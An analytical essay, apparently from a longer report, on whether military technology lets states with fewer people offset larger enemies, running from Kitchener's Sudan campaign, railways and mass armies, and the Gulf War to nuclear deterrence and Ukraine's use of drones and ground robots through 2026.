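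Kitchener had about half as many men as the Mahdists, so under the square law his soldiers had to be nearly four times as lethal to fight on equal terms. To produce the actual losses, they would have to have been almost 60 times as lethal, far more than the Me 262's nine-to-one advantage. The 60-fold figure is only rough, because a man with a spear can't kill anyone until he reaches his enemy, and very few of the Mahdists did.

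The Mahdists came closest to success when two large forces attacked a single brigade that was separated from the rest of Kitchener's army. The attacks came one after the other, so the brigade could fight off most of the first before turning to face the second. It had almost run out of ammunition when a British battalion arrived to help. If the two forces had attacked together, as the Mahdist leader intended, their numbers would have counted for more.

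The Mahdist leader escaped with about 10,000 followers and fought on until November 1899. Sudan then remained under British control until 1956. The Mahdists had some modern weapons because they had captured hundreds of rifles and some field guns when they destroyed an Egyptian army in 1883. But they could not make Maxims or magazine rifles, so they had no way to catch up with an opponent who kept buying better weapons.

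In 1914 the armies of Europe all had machine guns. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, notes that the machine gun helped attackers when only one side had it, but that once both sides did, it and barbed wire helped produce the trench stalemate of the First World War. On 1 July 1916, the first day of the Battle of the Somme, British infantry advanced on German trenches. Many of them were volunteers who had answered Kitchener's appeal for recruits. The British suffered about 57,000 casualties that day, including more than 19,000 dead.

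The machine gun was at least as deadly in 1916 as in 1898, but it no longer let a small army defeat a large one. Both sides needed enormous numbers of men to hold their lines and replace their losses.

### Railways and the mass army

Kitchener also relied on a railway, which he extended as he advanced to bring up supplies. The railway let a fairly small army fight deep inside Sudan. Railways made armies much bigger in Europe, where every major power had them.

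Before railways, soldiers could walk to a battlefield, but someone had to carry their food and ammunition. Most armies lived off the country they crossed, which limited their size. Napoleon's armies moved quickly partly because they would have starved if they had stayed in one place. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, argue that railways removed this limit and that the telegraph let commanders control the much larger armies that followed. Railways let governments bring far more of their latent power to the front. France was the first country to make major military use of them, in its Italian campaign of 1859.

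Onorato and colleagues compiled army sizes for thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. These are their figures for years when the powers were at war.

| Century | Average army | Largest army | Average share of population in the military |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 362,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 732,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 2 million | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2.76 million | 12.5 million | 3.4% |

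Railways were not the only reason armies grew. Showalter (2017), in *The Making of Mass Warfare 1789-1918*, attributes their growth in this period to an expanding population. This fits the data for the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, between which the average army nearly tripled in size while its share of the population hardly changed. But population growth can't explain why that share doubled in the twentieth century.

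Onorato and colleagues compared army sizes across 443 country-years of war, allowing for lasting differences between countries. After 1859, armies were larger by about 2 million men on average, and the share of the population in the military was 2.1 percentage points higher. They found no similar jump after 1789, although many historians credit the French Revolution with inventing the mass army by calling on the whole nation to fight. The jump after 1859 mostly disappeared when they added the length of each country's railways to the analysis, which suggests that railways account for it. Each additional 1,000 kilometers of track was associated with about 44,000 more troops, or 32,000 to 35,000 after further adjustments for factors such as population and income.

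Countries might have built more railways because they wanted large armies. Onorato and colleagues answer this with evidence from the researcher Dan Bogart that governments expecting war tended to nationalize railways but did not generally build more of them. The results also depend heavily on the two world wars. Leaving out the First World War makes no difference, but leaving out both does.

Railways also changed how governments found soldiers. Paying millions of men what they could earn in civilian jobs would have required ruinous taxes, so governments conscripted them. Many states already had some form of conscription, but the middle and upper classes could usually buy their way out or claim an exemption. Apart from Prussia, which adopted universal conscription in 1813, and a brief French experiment in 1793–94, the great powers closed these loopholes only after railways arrived. Austria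 did so in 1868, Japan in 1873, Russia in 1874, France in 1905 and Britain in 1916.

Before that, a small state with enough money could hire an army. Foreigners made up about half of the Dutch army in its long war against Spain. In several battles late in the Thirty Years War, more than four fifths of the troops under Swedish command were foreign. Sweden and the Netherlands could therefore field armies as large as those of much more populous states. This would have been much harder in 1914, when armies numbered in the millions and every great power kept its men for its own army. Technology was partly responsible for the close link between a state's population and the size of its army, so it is less surprising that newer technology might loosen it.

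### Offsetting Soviet numbers

During the Cold War, the United States and its European allies in NATO expected to face a larger Soviet army. In 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower's administration decided that matching it soldier for soldier would cost too much, and planned to answer a Soviet attack with nuclear weapons instead. The American stockpile grew from about 1,000 warheads that year to more than 18,000 in 1960. Eisenhower's plan was the first of what American planners later called offset strategies, attempts to make up for an enemy's numbers with better technology.

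The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, and over the next two decades it built enough bombs and missiles to destroy American cities. That made an American threat to start a nuclear war over West Germany much harder to believe. In the late 1970s the Pentagon turned to a second offset, which combined stealth aircraft, guided weapons, and sensors that could find targets far behind the front.

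The Soviet plan for war in Europe was to attack in waves, with fresh divisions following worn-out ones. American weapons that could find and destroy the later waves on the road would prevent the Soviet army from using its full numbers. In Lanchester's terms, they would make a large force fight in pieces. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, Soviet theorists of the 1980s thought these American advances were undermining Soviet plans, which relied on superior troop numbers and attack in waves. They called the change a "Military-Technical Revolution".

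Onorato and colleagues find that great-power armies in wartime shrank by about 1.2 million men on average after 1970, the year they use to mark the arrival of effective cruise missiles. They suggest that accurate long-range weapons made mass armies less useful and more vulnerable. This evidence is weaker than their evidence on railways because few great powers have fought wars since 1970, and the estimated effect of owning cruise missiles grows from about 400,000 fewer troops to more than 3 million when they add control variables. They also get similar results with nuclear weapons in place of cruise missiles, so they cannot separate the effects of the two.

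### What won the Gulf War?

NATO never fought the Soviet army, but in 1991 an American-led coalition used many of the new weapons to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. After an air campaign of nearly six weeks, coalition ground forces defeated the Iraqi army in about four days. *Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle 1996) reports that 240 of the coalition's 795,000 troops died, or fewer than one in 3,000. Israel's loss rate in its 1967 war, another famously one-sided victory, was more than ten times as high. Every published forecast had overestimated coalition casualties, and even the closest was too high by a factor of three.

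The coalition had more troops in the area than Iraq did, so the Gulf War is not a simple example of a small army beating a large one. Individual battles are better evidence. In a sandstorm at 73 Easting, part of an American cavalry regiment attacked a larger brigade of the Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops. The Americans destroyed 113 armored vehicles and caused about 600 casualties. Iraqi fire destroyed one American vehicle and killed one soldier.

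Most commentators credited the technology. They argued that aircraft had destroyed the Iraqi army or broken its will before the ground attack began, and that American tanks with thermal sights finished off the rest from beyond the range of Iraqi guns. Others thought the Iraqis had barely fought. Biddle rejects both explanations. About 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the bombing, and the Republican Guard had lost less than a quarter of its tanks. At 73 Easting, Guard soldiers stayed at their weapons, fired on passing American vehicles and counterattacked.

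Better tanks don't explain the result either. The US Marines used tanks from the 1960s, without thermal sights or modern armor, and lost fewer of them than the Army lost of its new tanks. In Army training exercises in California, a practice enemy with simulated Soviet tanks usually beat American units with the most modern equipment.

Biddle argues that the technology was devastating because the Iraqis made mistakes, and that neither the technology nor the mistakes would have been enough alone. Properly dug tank positions lie below ground level, where they are hard to see and hit. The Republican Guard instead piled loose sand around its vehicles. The piles were visible from thousands of meters away across the flat desert, and American shells went straight through them.

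Iraqi lookouts also failed to warn the main force that the Americans were coming. After weeks of bombing, crews had learned to stay out of their tanks, so when the attack began, many were in air raid shelters and assumed the explosions were another air strike. American crews were skilled enough to take advantage, and 85 percent of the regiment's shots at 73 Easting hit their targets.

A well-prepared defender would have given the same weapons far fewer chances. Biddle argues that without the Iraqi errors, coalition casualties would probably have matched or exceeded the prewar forecasts. He also thinks that earlier armies as careless as Iraq's did not suffer such lopsided defeats because older weapons were less able to exploit mistakes. A tank on a sand pile is in much more danger from a gun that can hit it at 3,000 meters in a sandstorm than from one that can hit it only in daylight and within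 500 meters.

This account explains more of the evidence than its rivals do, especially the Marines' low losses, but it has weaknesses. Biddle relied partly on computer reconstructions of 73 Easting, which let analysts change one factor at a time but can't show how real soldiers would have reacted. He concedes that skill is hard to measure, so the claim that earlier armies were as poor as Iraq's is a judgment. The practice enemy in California also knew the ground well, which may account for some of its wins.

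Many governments drew the simpler lesson that technology had won the Gulf War. Some American analysts described a "revolution in military affairs", in which information and precision strikes would decide wars. Malkasian, in *Long-term Implications of Gulf War on US Strategy and Concepts*, says that the later air campaigns in Bosnia and Kosovo reinforced the belief that air power could achieve American goals almost by itself, although local ground forces were fighting in both places. The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018) finds a similar emphasis in China, where military documents mention the need for better personnel but mostly stress making the services fight together with high technology.

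If technology alone won the 1991 Gulf War, a small country could gain a comparable advantage by buying autonomous weapons. If Biddle is right, how much it gains depends on how well its own people use the weapons and how badly the enemy hides and defends itself.

Software could supply some of the skill, since one good gunnery program can run on every machine. But most of the Iraqi failures were organizational, and buying better weapons doesn't fix those. Nobody laid mines, set up a working warning system or coordinated the artillery.

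### Nuclear weapons as an equalizer

Nuclear weapons have done more than anything else to let states with few people hold off larger ones. A conventional army protects a country by making an invasion likely to fail, which usually takes many soldiers. A nuclear-armed state can instead practice deterrence by punishment, threatening to destroy the attacker's cities, and the attacker can't prevent this by raising more troops. Even if India had six times as many soldiers as Pakistan, Delhi would be no safer from a Pakistani missile. The threat works only if some of the weapons would survive a first strike, and new sensors might make that harder to ensure.

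Israel, Pakistan and North Korea have all used nuclear weapons in this way, with different results.

- **Israel** has never confirmed having nuclear weapons, but most experts believe it has had them since the late 1960s. Egypt and Syria, which together had many times its population, attacked it anyway in October 1973. They were trying to recover land that Israel had taken in 1967, and more than 2,600 Israeli soldiers died. No coalition of Arab states has launched a full-scale war against Israel since, though its conventional victories and the peace treaty with Egypt in 1979 are also part of the reason.
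- **Pakistan** tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, two weeks after India did. India has nearly six times as many people. A year later, Pakistani troops crossed the line dividing Kashmir near the town of Kargil. India lost more than 500 soldiers in driving them back, but it kept its forces on its own side of the line. It has bombed targets inside Pakistan since then, in 2019 and 2025, without sending an army in.
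- **North Korea**, with about 26 million people, tested its first nuclear device in 2006. It faces South Korea, which has twice its population, and the United States. Neither has tried to overthrow its government, whereas Iraq's in 2003 and Libya's in 2011, neither of which had nuclear weapons, fell to American-led or NATO-backed campaigns.

North Korea is the hardest of these cases to interpret. Between 1953 and its first nuclear test in 2006, it relied on a huge army, artillery within range of Seoul and an alliance with China, and nobody invaded it then either. It still keeps more than a million people in uniform, so it has not given up on numbers. Nuclear weapons probably made an invasion less attractive, but it is difficult to say by how much.

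Nuclear weapons also deter only some attacks. A threat to destroy cities is believable when a state's survival is at stake, but much less so over a strip of desert or a mountain post. Israel in 1973 and both sides at Kargil still needed conventional soldiers. Nuclear weapons are also of little use for taking and governing territory. They therefore weaken the link between population and power much more for a state that wants only to survive than for one that wants to win a limited war.

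Nuclear weapons have also spread slowly. More than eighty years after the first atomic test, only nine states have them. They are expensive, governments can monitor most civilian uses of their main ingredients, and the great powers have worked hard to keep others from building them.

### How fast rivals copy

These cases suggest that a technological substitute for numbers works as long as the enemy can't copy it. The Mahdists never got the chance to copy Britain's machine guns, but Germany already had its own when Britain attacked on the Somme. The Soviet Union needed about two decades to erode the first American offset. Iraq had no comparable precision weapons or satellites, and no time to acquire them before it lost.

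Nuclear deterrence is an exception. When the Soviet Union built its own arsenal, the United States lost a cheap way of defending Europe, but both countries could still deter an attack on themselves. Pakistan can deter an Indian invasion even though India also has nuclear weapons. These weapons keep much of their value when the enemy has them too, because they can punish an attacker regardless of who wins the battle. Most of the AI-enabled weapons that might replace soldiers, such as drones and robotic fighters, are more like machine guns, which give a state an edge in battle that it loses when its enemy gets them too.

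How long an advantage lasts depends on how quickly others can adopt the same weapons and methods. Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory explains that speed by financial cost and organizational disruption. Financial cost depends on the price of each unit and whether the underlying technology has a civilian market. Weapons built from commercial technology spread faster because companies develop that technology for profit and sell it widely. Organizational disruption depends on how far a military has to change its idea of its main task, and whether the change threatens the status of its leading officers.

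Expensive weapons tend to favor states that are already rich, but weapons that require new ways of fighting can hurt those states, because a military that leads under the old methods has the most invested in them. Britain built the first aircraft carrier in 1918, but its navy was the best at fighting with battleships and at first used carriers mainly to launch aircraft that spotted targets for the battleships. The Japanese and American navies, with less invested in battleships, used carriers as floating airfields and overtook the British. The Soviet Union later spent decades trying to operate carriers in the same way and failed.

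Acquiring new equipment is often easier than learning to use it well. By the middle of the nineteenth century, every country in Europe had railways, rifles and the telegraph, but Prussia was the first to combine them to move and concentrate its armies quickly. In 1940, Britain, France and Germany all had tanks, trucks, radios and aircraft. Germany won in France because it had worked out a better way to use them together.

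The theory puts different military uses of AI in different places:

| Technology | Cost of copying | Disruption to the military | How quickly it spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railways | High, but commercial demand paid for much of it | High | Tracks spread quickly, Prussian methods more slowly |
| Aircraft carriers | Very high | High | Few navies have mastered them |
| Stealth aircraft | Very high, with no civilian market | Low, since pilots still fly them | Very slowly |
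| AI that analyzes images | Low once someone has trained it | Low | Quickly |
| AI that coordinates a battle | Uncertain, with few civilian equivalents | High | Probably slowly |
| Cheap drones | Low, since many parts are commercial | Low in small numbers, high in large ones | The machines quickly, large-scale use more slowly |

AI software costs much more to create than to copy. Training an advanced model takes a great deal of computing power, but running it afterward takes much less. Horowitz gives the example of the MQ-9 Reaper, an American drone that a pilot flies from the ground. An autonomous version could look identical, because only the software would be different. A rival that already has suitable drones could catch up by stealing or buying the software, or by developing its own.

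In 2018, Horowitz left open how much of this software would come from civilian companies. If most of it does, many countries could follow the leaders closely. Companies have since released capable AI models that anyone can download, which makes this more plausible for tasks such as recognizing objects. Software that coordinates a whole battle has few civilian equivalents and has to keep working when an enemy jams or deceives it, so the first country to develop it might keep its lead longer.

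Cheap drones are easy to buy, and their motors, cameras and batteries have large civilian markets. But using them in very large numbers requires new units, different training and a reliable supply of replacements. It may also mean spending less on crewed aircraft and tanks, which established officers tend to resist. Horowitz points to the US Air Force, whose leaders were mostly fighter pilots and were slow to invest in uncrewed aircraft. The United States also stopped funding the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on carriers by itself.

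Software that sorts drone video for an existing intelligence unit threatens nobody's career, so militaries can adopt it with little argument. A smaller or younger military with fewer established units to protect might reorganize around drones faster than a large one, which would give it a real but temporary advantage.

Fast copying would also make numbers matter again. Horowitz argues that if no country can keep a lead in quality, militaries will have systems of roughly equal quality and will try to win by having more of them. At first this would mean more machines, which favors states with money and factories. A small state that had cut its army because its software was better would be vulnerable once a larger neighbor caught up, because the neighbor would have equally good drones and more soldiers.

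## How far have machines replaced soldiers in Ukraine?

Since February 2022 Ukraine has been fighting Russia, a country with nearly four times its population, and has been short of infantry for most of that time. It has used drones and land robots on a scale no army had tried before. The war is the best evidence so far on whether machines can replace soldiers, but much of that evidence comes from people with a reason to exaggerate. Both governments understate their own losses and overstate the enemy's, and most counts of what drones destroy come from the units that fly them.

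### Two armies short of people

Figures for Russia have improved. Janis Kluge, an expert on Russia's economy at a German research institute, tracks recruitment through Russian finance ministry data, and *Putin struggles to replenish huge troop losses* (Cole, 2026) reports the latest numbers. In November 2026 the exiled news outlets Meduza and Mediazona counted about 490,000 military deaths in 11.7 million records that hackers had taken from Russia's statistics agency, based on where and how people had died and whether the record showed military service (The Moscow Times, *New Analysis of Rosstat Leak Puts Russian Military Death Toll at 490K*, 2026). The BBC analyzed the leaked data separately and counted 490,334 (CBS News, *More than 490,000 Russian soldiers have died during Ukraine war*, 2026). The two counts agree, but any gap in the leaked files affects both.

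Ukraine has had no comparable leak. Figures for Ukraine come from officials such as President Volodymyr Zelensky and from outside estimates, including one by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American research institute. The population figure below is from *Ukraine grapples with a shortage of troops at the front* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

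| | Ukraine | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Population | about 39 million | about 144 million |
| New soldiers per month, 2025 | 25,000 to 27,000 (Zelensky) | about 34,000 (Kluge) |
| New soldiers per month, 2026 | no reliable figure | about 30,000 (Kluge) |
| Soldiers killed (disputed) | 55,000 by February 2026 (Zelensky); 100,000 to 140,000 by December 2025 (CSIS) | at least 490,000 by late September 2026 (leaked records); perhaps over 720,000 (Meduza and Mediazona) |
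| Deserted or absent without leave | about 200,000 in early 2026 (Ukraine's defense minister) | over 20,000 criminal cases by mid-2025 (Mediazona), certainly an undercount |

In 2025 Russia took in only about 1.3 times as many soldiers as Ukraine, although it had 3.7 times the population. Ukraine conscripts men, while Russia mostly pays volunteers. The average Russian signing bonus was 1.68 million rubles, or about $20,200, on 1 December 2026, up 31 percent in a year. Even so, only 30,200 people signed contracts that November, down from 36,600 a year earlier.

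Russia could conscript many more people. It has done so once in this war, in autumn 2022, and hundreds of thousands of Russians left the country. In August 2026, Ukraine's presidential office claimed that Russia planned to mobilize 300,000 people that year and 300,000 the next (York, 2026, *Ukraine reveals latest intelligence on Russia's mobilization plans*). By early December, President Vladimir Putin had not ordered this mobilization. Russia has therefore left much of its latent power unused, and the war has tested Ukraine's machines against the army Russia could hire.

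The death figures are very uncertain. If the CSIS range for Ukrainian deaths is right, between 3.5 and 7 Russian soldiers have died for each Ukrainian, though the true ratios are somewhat lower because the Ukrainian range stops nine months before the Russian count. At 3.5 to 1, the two countries have lost about the same share of their populations, and Ukraine gains no advantage in a war of attrition. At 7 to 1, Russia is losing people twice as fast relative to its population. The same CSIS study put Russian deaths at no more than 325,000 by the end of 2025, which now looks low, so its Ukrainian range may be wrong too.

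Russia now seems to be losing soldiers faster than it replaces them. Western officials said in August that it was recruiting about 1,000 people a day and losing 6,000 more a month than it recruited (Walker 2026, *Russia ‘losing 6,000 more troops in Ukraine each month’*), which implies about 36,000 losses a month. Ukraine's command claims that more than 50,000 Russians were killed or wounded in October (Легалов, *Отрицательный рост. Армия РФ теряет людей и почти не продвигается*, Radio Liberty). Some of the difference may be wounded men who later return to their units, and some may be overcounting.

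Ukraine's shortage of soldiers comes as much from unwillingness to serve as from demography. It has about 6.8 million men aged 25 to 59, some of them disabled or already wounded. Mykhailo Fedorov, then defense minister, said early in 2026 that about 2 million men were evading service. The 200,000 soldiers who had deserted or left their units equal nearly eight months of call-ups. The 53rd Brigade alone recorded up to 380 absences a month in spring 2026, according to NV's *Ukraine's 53rd Brigade improves recruitment and AWOL returns* (2026). At 380 a month, a brigade of 4,000 soldiers, a normal size, would lose all of them within a year.

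### Drones and the thinning of the line

Ukraine has responded by building drones in enormous numbers. The most common kind is the first-person-view drone, a small weapon that a remote pilot flies into its target using the view from its camera. The defense ministry bought more than 1.5 million drones in 2024 and planned to buy about 4.5 million first-person-view drones in 2025. The 2025 plan comes to about 12,000 a day, or ten for each kilometer of the 1,250-kilometer front. These drones cost a few hundred dollars each, so Ukraine could afford far more of them than of any earlier guided weapon.

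Drones now do most of the damage. In February 2025, researchers at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, credited small drones with 60 to 70 percent of the Russian equipment that Ukraine damaged or destroyed. Zelensky said in January 2026 that drones accounted for more than 80 percent of targets destroyed. Published estimates of drones' share of casualties are similar. The Ukrainian figure may overstate the role of drones, because drones film their own hits, unlike artillery shells, and Ukrainian units earn points for confirmed results that they can exchange for equipment. Drones also finish off some soldiers and vehicles that mines or shells have already stopped.

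With so many drones overhead, a few soldiers can watch a long stretch of ground. Livingstone (2026), in *‘We don’t have infantry’*, reports that in some sectors no more than 12 fighters hold 5 to 10 kilometers. That is roughly one to two and a half fighters per kilometer, far fewer than NATO planners assumed in the Cold War. Livingstone also reports that many frontline units have only 50 to 60 percent of their intended strength, and some have as little as 30 percent. Analysts put the army's overall shortfall at 300,000.

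Machines have reduced the number of Ukrainian soldiers on the front line much more than the size of the army. Ukraine still has about a million people in its armed forces, or 800 for each kilometer of front. Most of them work away from the trenches, flying drones, firing artillery, driving, making repairs, treating the wounded, training recruits, shooting down missiles and guarding other borders.

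### What the ground robots do

Drones have also made it very dangerous to reach the soldiers who remain. Russian first-person-view drones now cover the roads near the front so thoroughly that trucks can't bring up food and ammunition or take out the wounded as they did earlier in the war. Farrell (2026) explains in *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* that Ukraine turned to uncrewed ground vehicles for this reason. Almost every Ukrainian brigade now has a unit of these land robots, which are usually the size of a cart or a small car.

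| Month in 2026 | Missions by Ukrainian ground robots | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| January | 7,511 | Farrell |
| August | more than 25,000 | UNITED24 Media |
| October | 31,398 | Farrell |
| November | 31,769 | УНН |

The August figure comes from *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* by UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet. The November figure comes from the news agency УНН's *Более 200 тысяч миссий за 11 месяцев* (2026), which reports 203,019 missions in the first eleven months of the year. Growth almost stopped in November. Mud, a shortage of vehicles or a lack of trained crews could each explain that, and one month isn't enough to tell.

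The great majority of these missions are simple supply runs. Robots also evacuate casualties, lay and clear mines, scout, launch drones and attack. A thousand missions a day is less than one per kilometer of front. The count doesn't measure how much each robot carried or how far it traveled, and the points system gives units a reason to log every run.

Some robots hold ground. In late 2025, Ukraine's Third Army Corps reported that a machine-gun robot had held a position for 45 days. Soldiers did not have to live in the trench, but people still had to reload and service the robot about every two days.

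Mykola Zinkevych, who commands the corps's strike robots, says robots took over up to 80 percent of supply tasks and 90 percent of evacuations in its 2026 offensive near the town of Lyman, according to 24 Канал's *Первый в истории штурм с использованием исключительно роботов* (2026). The Ukrainian channel adds that robots in effect replaced about 6,000 infantry there. The percentages are plausible for a corps that specializes in robots, but the 6,000 figure is harder to accept. The whole Ukrainian army ran about 1,000 robot missions a day that autumn, so even if this one corps had run all of them, each mission would have had to do the daily work of six soldiers. Even if the figure is right, it equals 2 percent of the army's estimated shortfall.

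### Twenty-eight robots near Lyman

Reports emerged in early November 2026 that the same corps had attacked a Russian motor rifle division near the Zherebets River without using infantry. According to 24 Канал, the attacking force was a platoon of 28 remotely operated ground robots.

Eighteen of the robots each carried two Swedish AT4 anti-tank launchers for destroying light fortifications and armored vehicles. Two heavier robots carried American Mk 19 grenade launchers to keep the defenders under cover. The Mk 19 can fire up to 390 rounds a minute and hit targets up to 2,200 meters away. The other eight carried explosives and were meant to drive into Russian trenches and blow up.

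Russian sources said they stopped the robots with massed first-person-view drones and bombs dropped by other drones. The journalist Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, also concludes that the Russian drones won, but argues that the defeat hardly matters because Ukraine is building ground robots by the tens of thousands. 24 Канал argues that the precedent matters more than the territory. Both arguments assume that losing the robots is less serious than losing a platoon of people, which is surely true, but neither shows that such an attack can take and hold a position.

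Using robots in the attack probably saved lives without greatly reducing the number of people needed. 24 Канал does not report how many operators took part, but if each robot had one, the assault used 28, about as many people as an ordinary infantry platoon, plus the crews who loaded and repaired the vehicles. The attack failed, but the operators survived.

The Lyman attack also wasn't quite the first of its kind. In December 2024, Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with only ground robots and drones. In May 2026, another brigade attacked a Russian shelter with three robots, one of which drew attention while another delivered 300 kilograms of explosives. The Lyman attack was bigger and better armed, but it failed against the same weapon that has made life so hard for human infantry.

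### Remote control and autonomy

Almost all of these machines are remotely operated weapons, so each one in action still needs a pilot. The enemy also jams drones by broadcasting noise on the frequencies that carry their video and the pilots' commands. The picture often disappears in the last few hundred meters, when the drone is low and close to the jammer. Crews respond by flying a second drone as a radio relay, adding a specialist to look for clear frequencies, or sending several drones at one target, all of which require more people per hit.

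Ground robots are even harder to operate, because hills and vegetation block their signals. 24 Канал calls this the main obstacle to larger robot assaults and recommends fiber-optic control or some onboard AI.

A fiber-optic drone unrolls a thin glass cable behind it as it flies. Jammers can't disrupt a signal inside the cable, so more drones reach their targets. But the cable adds weight and can snag, and the drone still needs a pilot for the whole flight.

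With onboard terminal guidance, the pilot finds and marks a target, and the drone steers itself for the final stretch even if the link breaks. In March 2025, Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, estimated that this kind of autonomy could raise the share of drones that hit from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. A crew would then need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine, so it could destroy several times as many targets without any pilot flying more drones at once. Developers and military units tend to quote their best cases, so the usual gain is probably smaller.

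Ukraine may have gone further toward autonomous weapons in 2026. In June it reportedly used AI-guided Hornet drones against targets around Mariupol, on Russia's supply route to Crimea. The Straits Times' *The killing machines taking over men in Ukraine* (2026), an opinion piece, describes the drones as locking on to targets and striking without human intervention. They were autonomous weapons if they chose the individual trucks or fuel tanks themselves, but closer to cruise missiles if someone picked each target before launch and the software only recognized it on arrival. The article doesn't specify which, and its account is second-hand.

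Either way, the strikes matter for staffing because nobody had to pilot the drones on the long flight behind Russian lines. Finding a truck on a known supply road is easier for software than telling Ukrainian from Russian infantry in a ruined village, so autonomy is likely to reach the rear before it reaches the trenches. The same article seems wrong to credit autonomous systems with creating the 40-kilometer belt in which drones attack anything that moves, since Farrell attributes the danger on the Ukrainian side to first-person-view drones, which people fly.

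### How many people does a drone need?

The Economist reported in March 2026 that operating a single small drone can take up to six people.

In a few units, software has reduced the number of people needed per drone. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that a Ukrainian unit was using software from the company Swarmer to coordinate one reconnaissance drone and two small bombers. The drones set the timing of the bomb drops themselves. The job took a planner, a drone operator and a navigator, instead of the nine people it would otherwise have needed. That is one drone per person rather than one for every three people, not counting drivers and mechanics. Larger groups have been tested, but three drones and three people is a better guide to what has worked in combat.

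Ukraine's experience covers roughly the range from one sixth to one. In the earlier invented example, the populous state kept its whole advantage over that range. The comparison needs adjusting because the formula counts machines operating at the same time, whereas a first-person-view drone flies for minutes and then explodes. For such weapons, launches per crew per day matter more.

A crew of six that launched ten drones a day would use 3,650 a year, so about 1,230 crews, or 7,400 people, could launch all 4.5 million drones that Ukraine planned to buy in 2025. Allowing three shifts of crews for rest and losses brings the total to around 22,000 people, or 2 percent of the armed forces. The launch rate is a guess, but the result fits a claim by Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's separate drone branch, that the branch has roughly 2 percent of the country's military personnel and accounts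 for about a third of confirmed hits.

On these numbers, a small state can find enough drone crews even at six people per drone. Cutting crews from six to two would free perhaps 15,000 people, which would help but fall far short of filling a gap of 300,000. Most of the missing soldiers are infantry and the people who support them, and the pilots' software doesn't do those jobs.

### Did the machines save Ukraine's army?

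There is a good case that machines have replaced soldiers in Ukraine. With brigades at half strength, Ukraine has prevented a breakthrough by a much larger army, and Russia loses many soldiers for small gains. Fedorov said in February 2026 that Russia was losing 156 soldiers for each square kilometer it took in the Donetsk region. He wanted to raise this above 200, the level at which he thought further advance would become impossible.

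The best evidence is Operation Vivaldi, an offensive near Lyman that ran from March to October 2026. Axe (2026) reports in *Ukraine Counterattacked Under A Blanket Of Air Power* that an outnumbered Ukrainian force drove parts of two Russian armies back across the Zherebets and reversed 18 months of Russian gains. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's 3rd Corps makes history by dropping combat robots behind Russian lines* (2026) describes heavy drones dropping robots packed with explosives. Axe estimates that Ukraine retook about 88 square kilometers (34 square miles), while 24 Канал puts the figure at twice that. Along the whole front, Russia lost 189 square kilometers more than it captured in September, according to the Black Bird Group, a Finnish team of analysts cited by Легалов.

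Robots do not appear to have won the Vivaldi counteroffensive alone, just as technology did not win the Gulf War alone in Biddle's account. *Vivaldi counteroffensive advanced after Ukraine took Russia's drones out of the fight* (Zoria, 2026) reports that the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, thinks Ukraine first won the drone battle, because Ukrainian armored vehicles reached heavy Russian fortifications without coming under drone attack. *Armored assaults aren't dead* (Axe, 2026) credits infantry in armored trucks. Robots cleared mines and blew up bunkers, and soldiers then rode in to hold the ground.

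Skeptics also point to Russian infiltration where Ukrainian infantry is too thin. A line with one or two soldiers per kilometer has gaps that drones can't always cover, especially in fog, rain or ruined towns. Russia has learned to send groups of two or three men through these gaps, often on foot, to hide behind the line until enough of them have gathered to fight. In August 2025, such groups pushed more than ten kilometers past the front near Dobropillia before Ukraine sent reserves to stop them. Russian soldiers later entered the city of Pokrovsk in the same way. Many of the infiltrators die, but a defender without infantry nearby can't easily clear out the survivors.

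The shortage of soldiers also leaves units with little rest and few reserves. Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute told the Associated Press that units suffer more casualties when they are tired because the army can't rotate them often enough. Without reserves, commanders struggle to turn a temporary advantage into a longer offensive. A deputy battalion commander near Pokrovsk said his unit had barely enough people to hold its sector. "To move forward would inevitably mean greater losses," he added.

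Both sides are probably right about different tasks. Drones let armies defend with far fewer infantry than before. The evidence that they reduce the infantry needed to retake and hold land is much weaker, and Vivaldi, the most successful example, used many soldiers.

Russia has also kept pace. It was the first to use fiber-optic drones on a large scale, in 2024, and Ukraine followed. Russia's elite drone formation, Rubicon, hunts Ukrainian drone crews, so distance protects those crews less than it did. Russia fields supply robots too. Ukraine says it hit more than 4,000 of them in 2026, forcing Russia to use troops and armored vehicles for supply runs (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*). The Ukrainian General Staff's tally is only 3,213 since 2022, and the larger number may include robots that were damaged or hit twice.

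Both armies are automating, so it is hard to say how much Ukraine's machines have narrowed Russia's advantage in people, as opposed to changing how both countries use their people. Ukraine has held its lead for short periods, as it did with drones over Lyman in September.

### Help from abroad and a war half fought

Ukraine, a country of 39 million people, has relied on foreign money and technology to field these machines. Its taxes pay for only part of the war, and European governments cover much of the rest. In December 2025 the European Union agreed to lend it €90 billion over two years. Early Ukrainian drones consisted mostly of Chinese parts, and Russia buys from the same suppliers. Many Ukrainian units rely on the American satellite network Starlink for communications, including links to ground robots.

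Allies also supply intelligence, which matters greatly to an army that depends on finding targets. The United States stopped sharing it for about a week in March 2025. During the pause, Ukraine lost Sudzha, the main town it held in Russia's Kursk region. Russian drones had already cut the supply road, so the pause was not the only cause and may not have been the main one.

A small state without rich allies would have to pay for all this itself. It would also need people who can keep changing the machines. More than 450 Ukrainian companies work on military technology, and new versions of their machines can reach the front within days. A country could import the drones more easily than the connection between engineers and soldiers.

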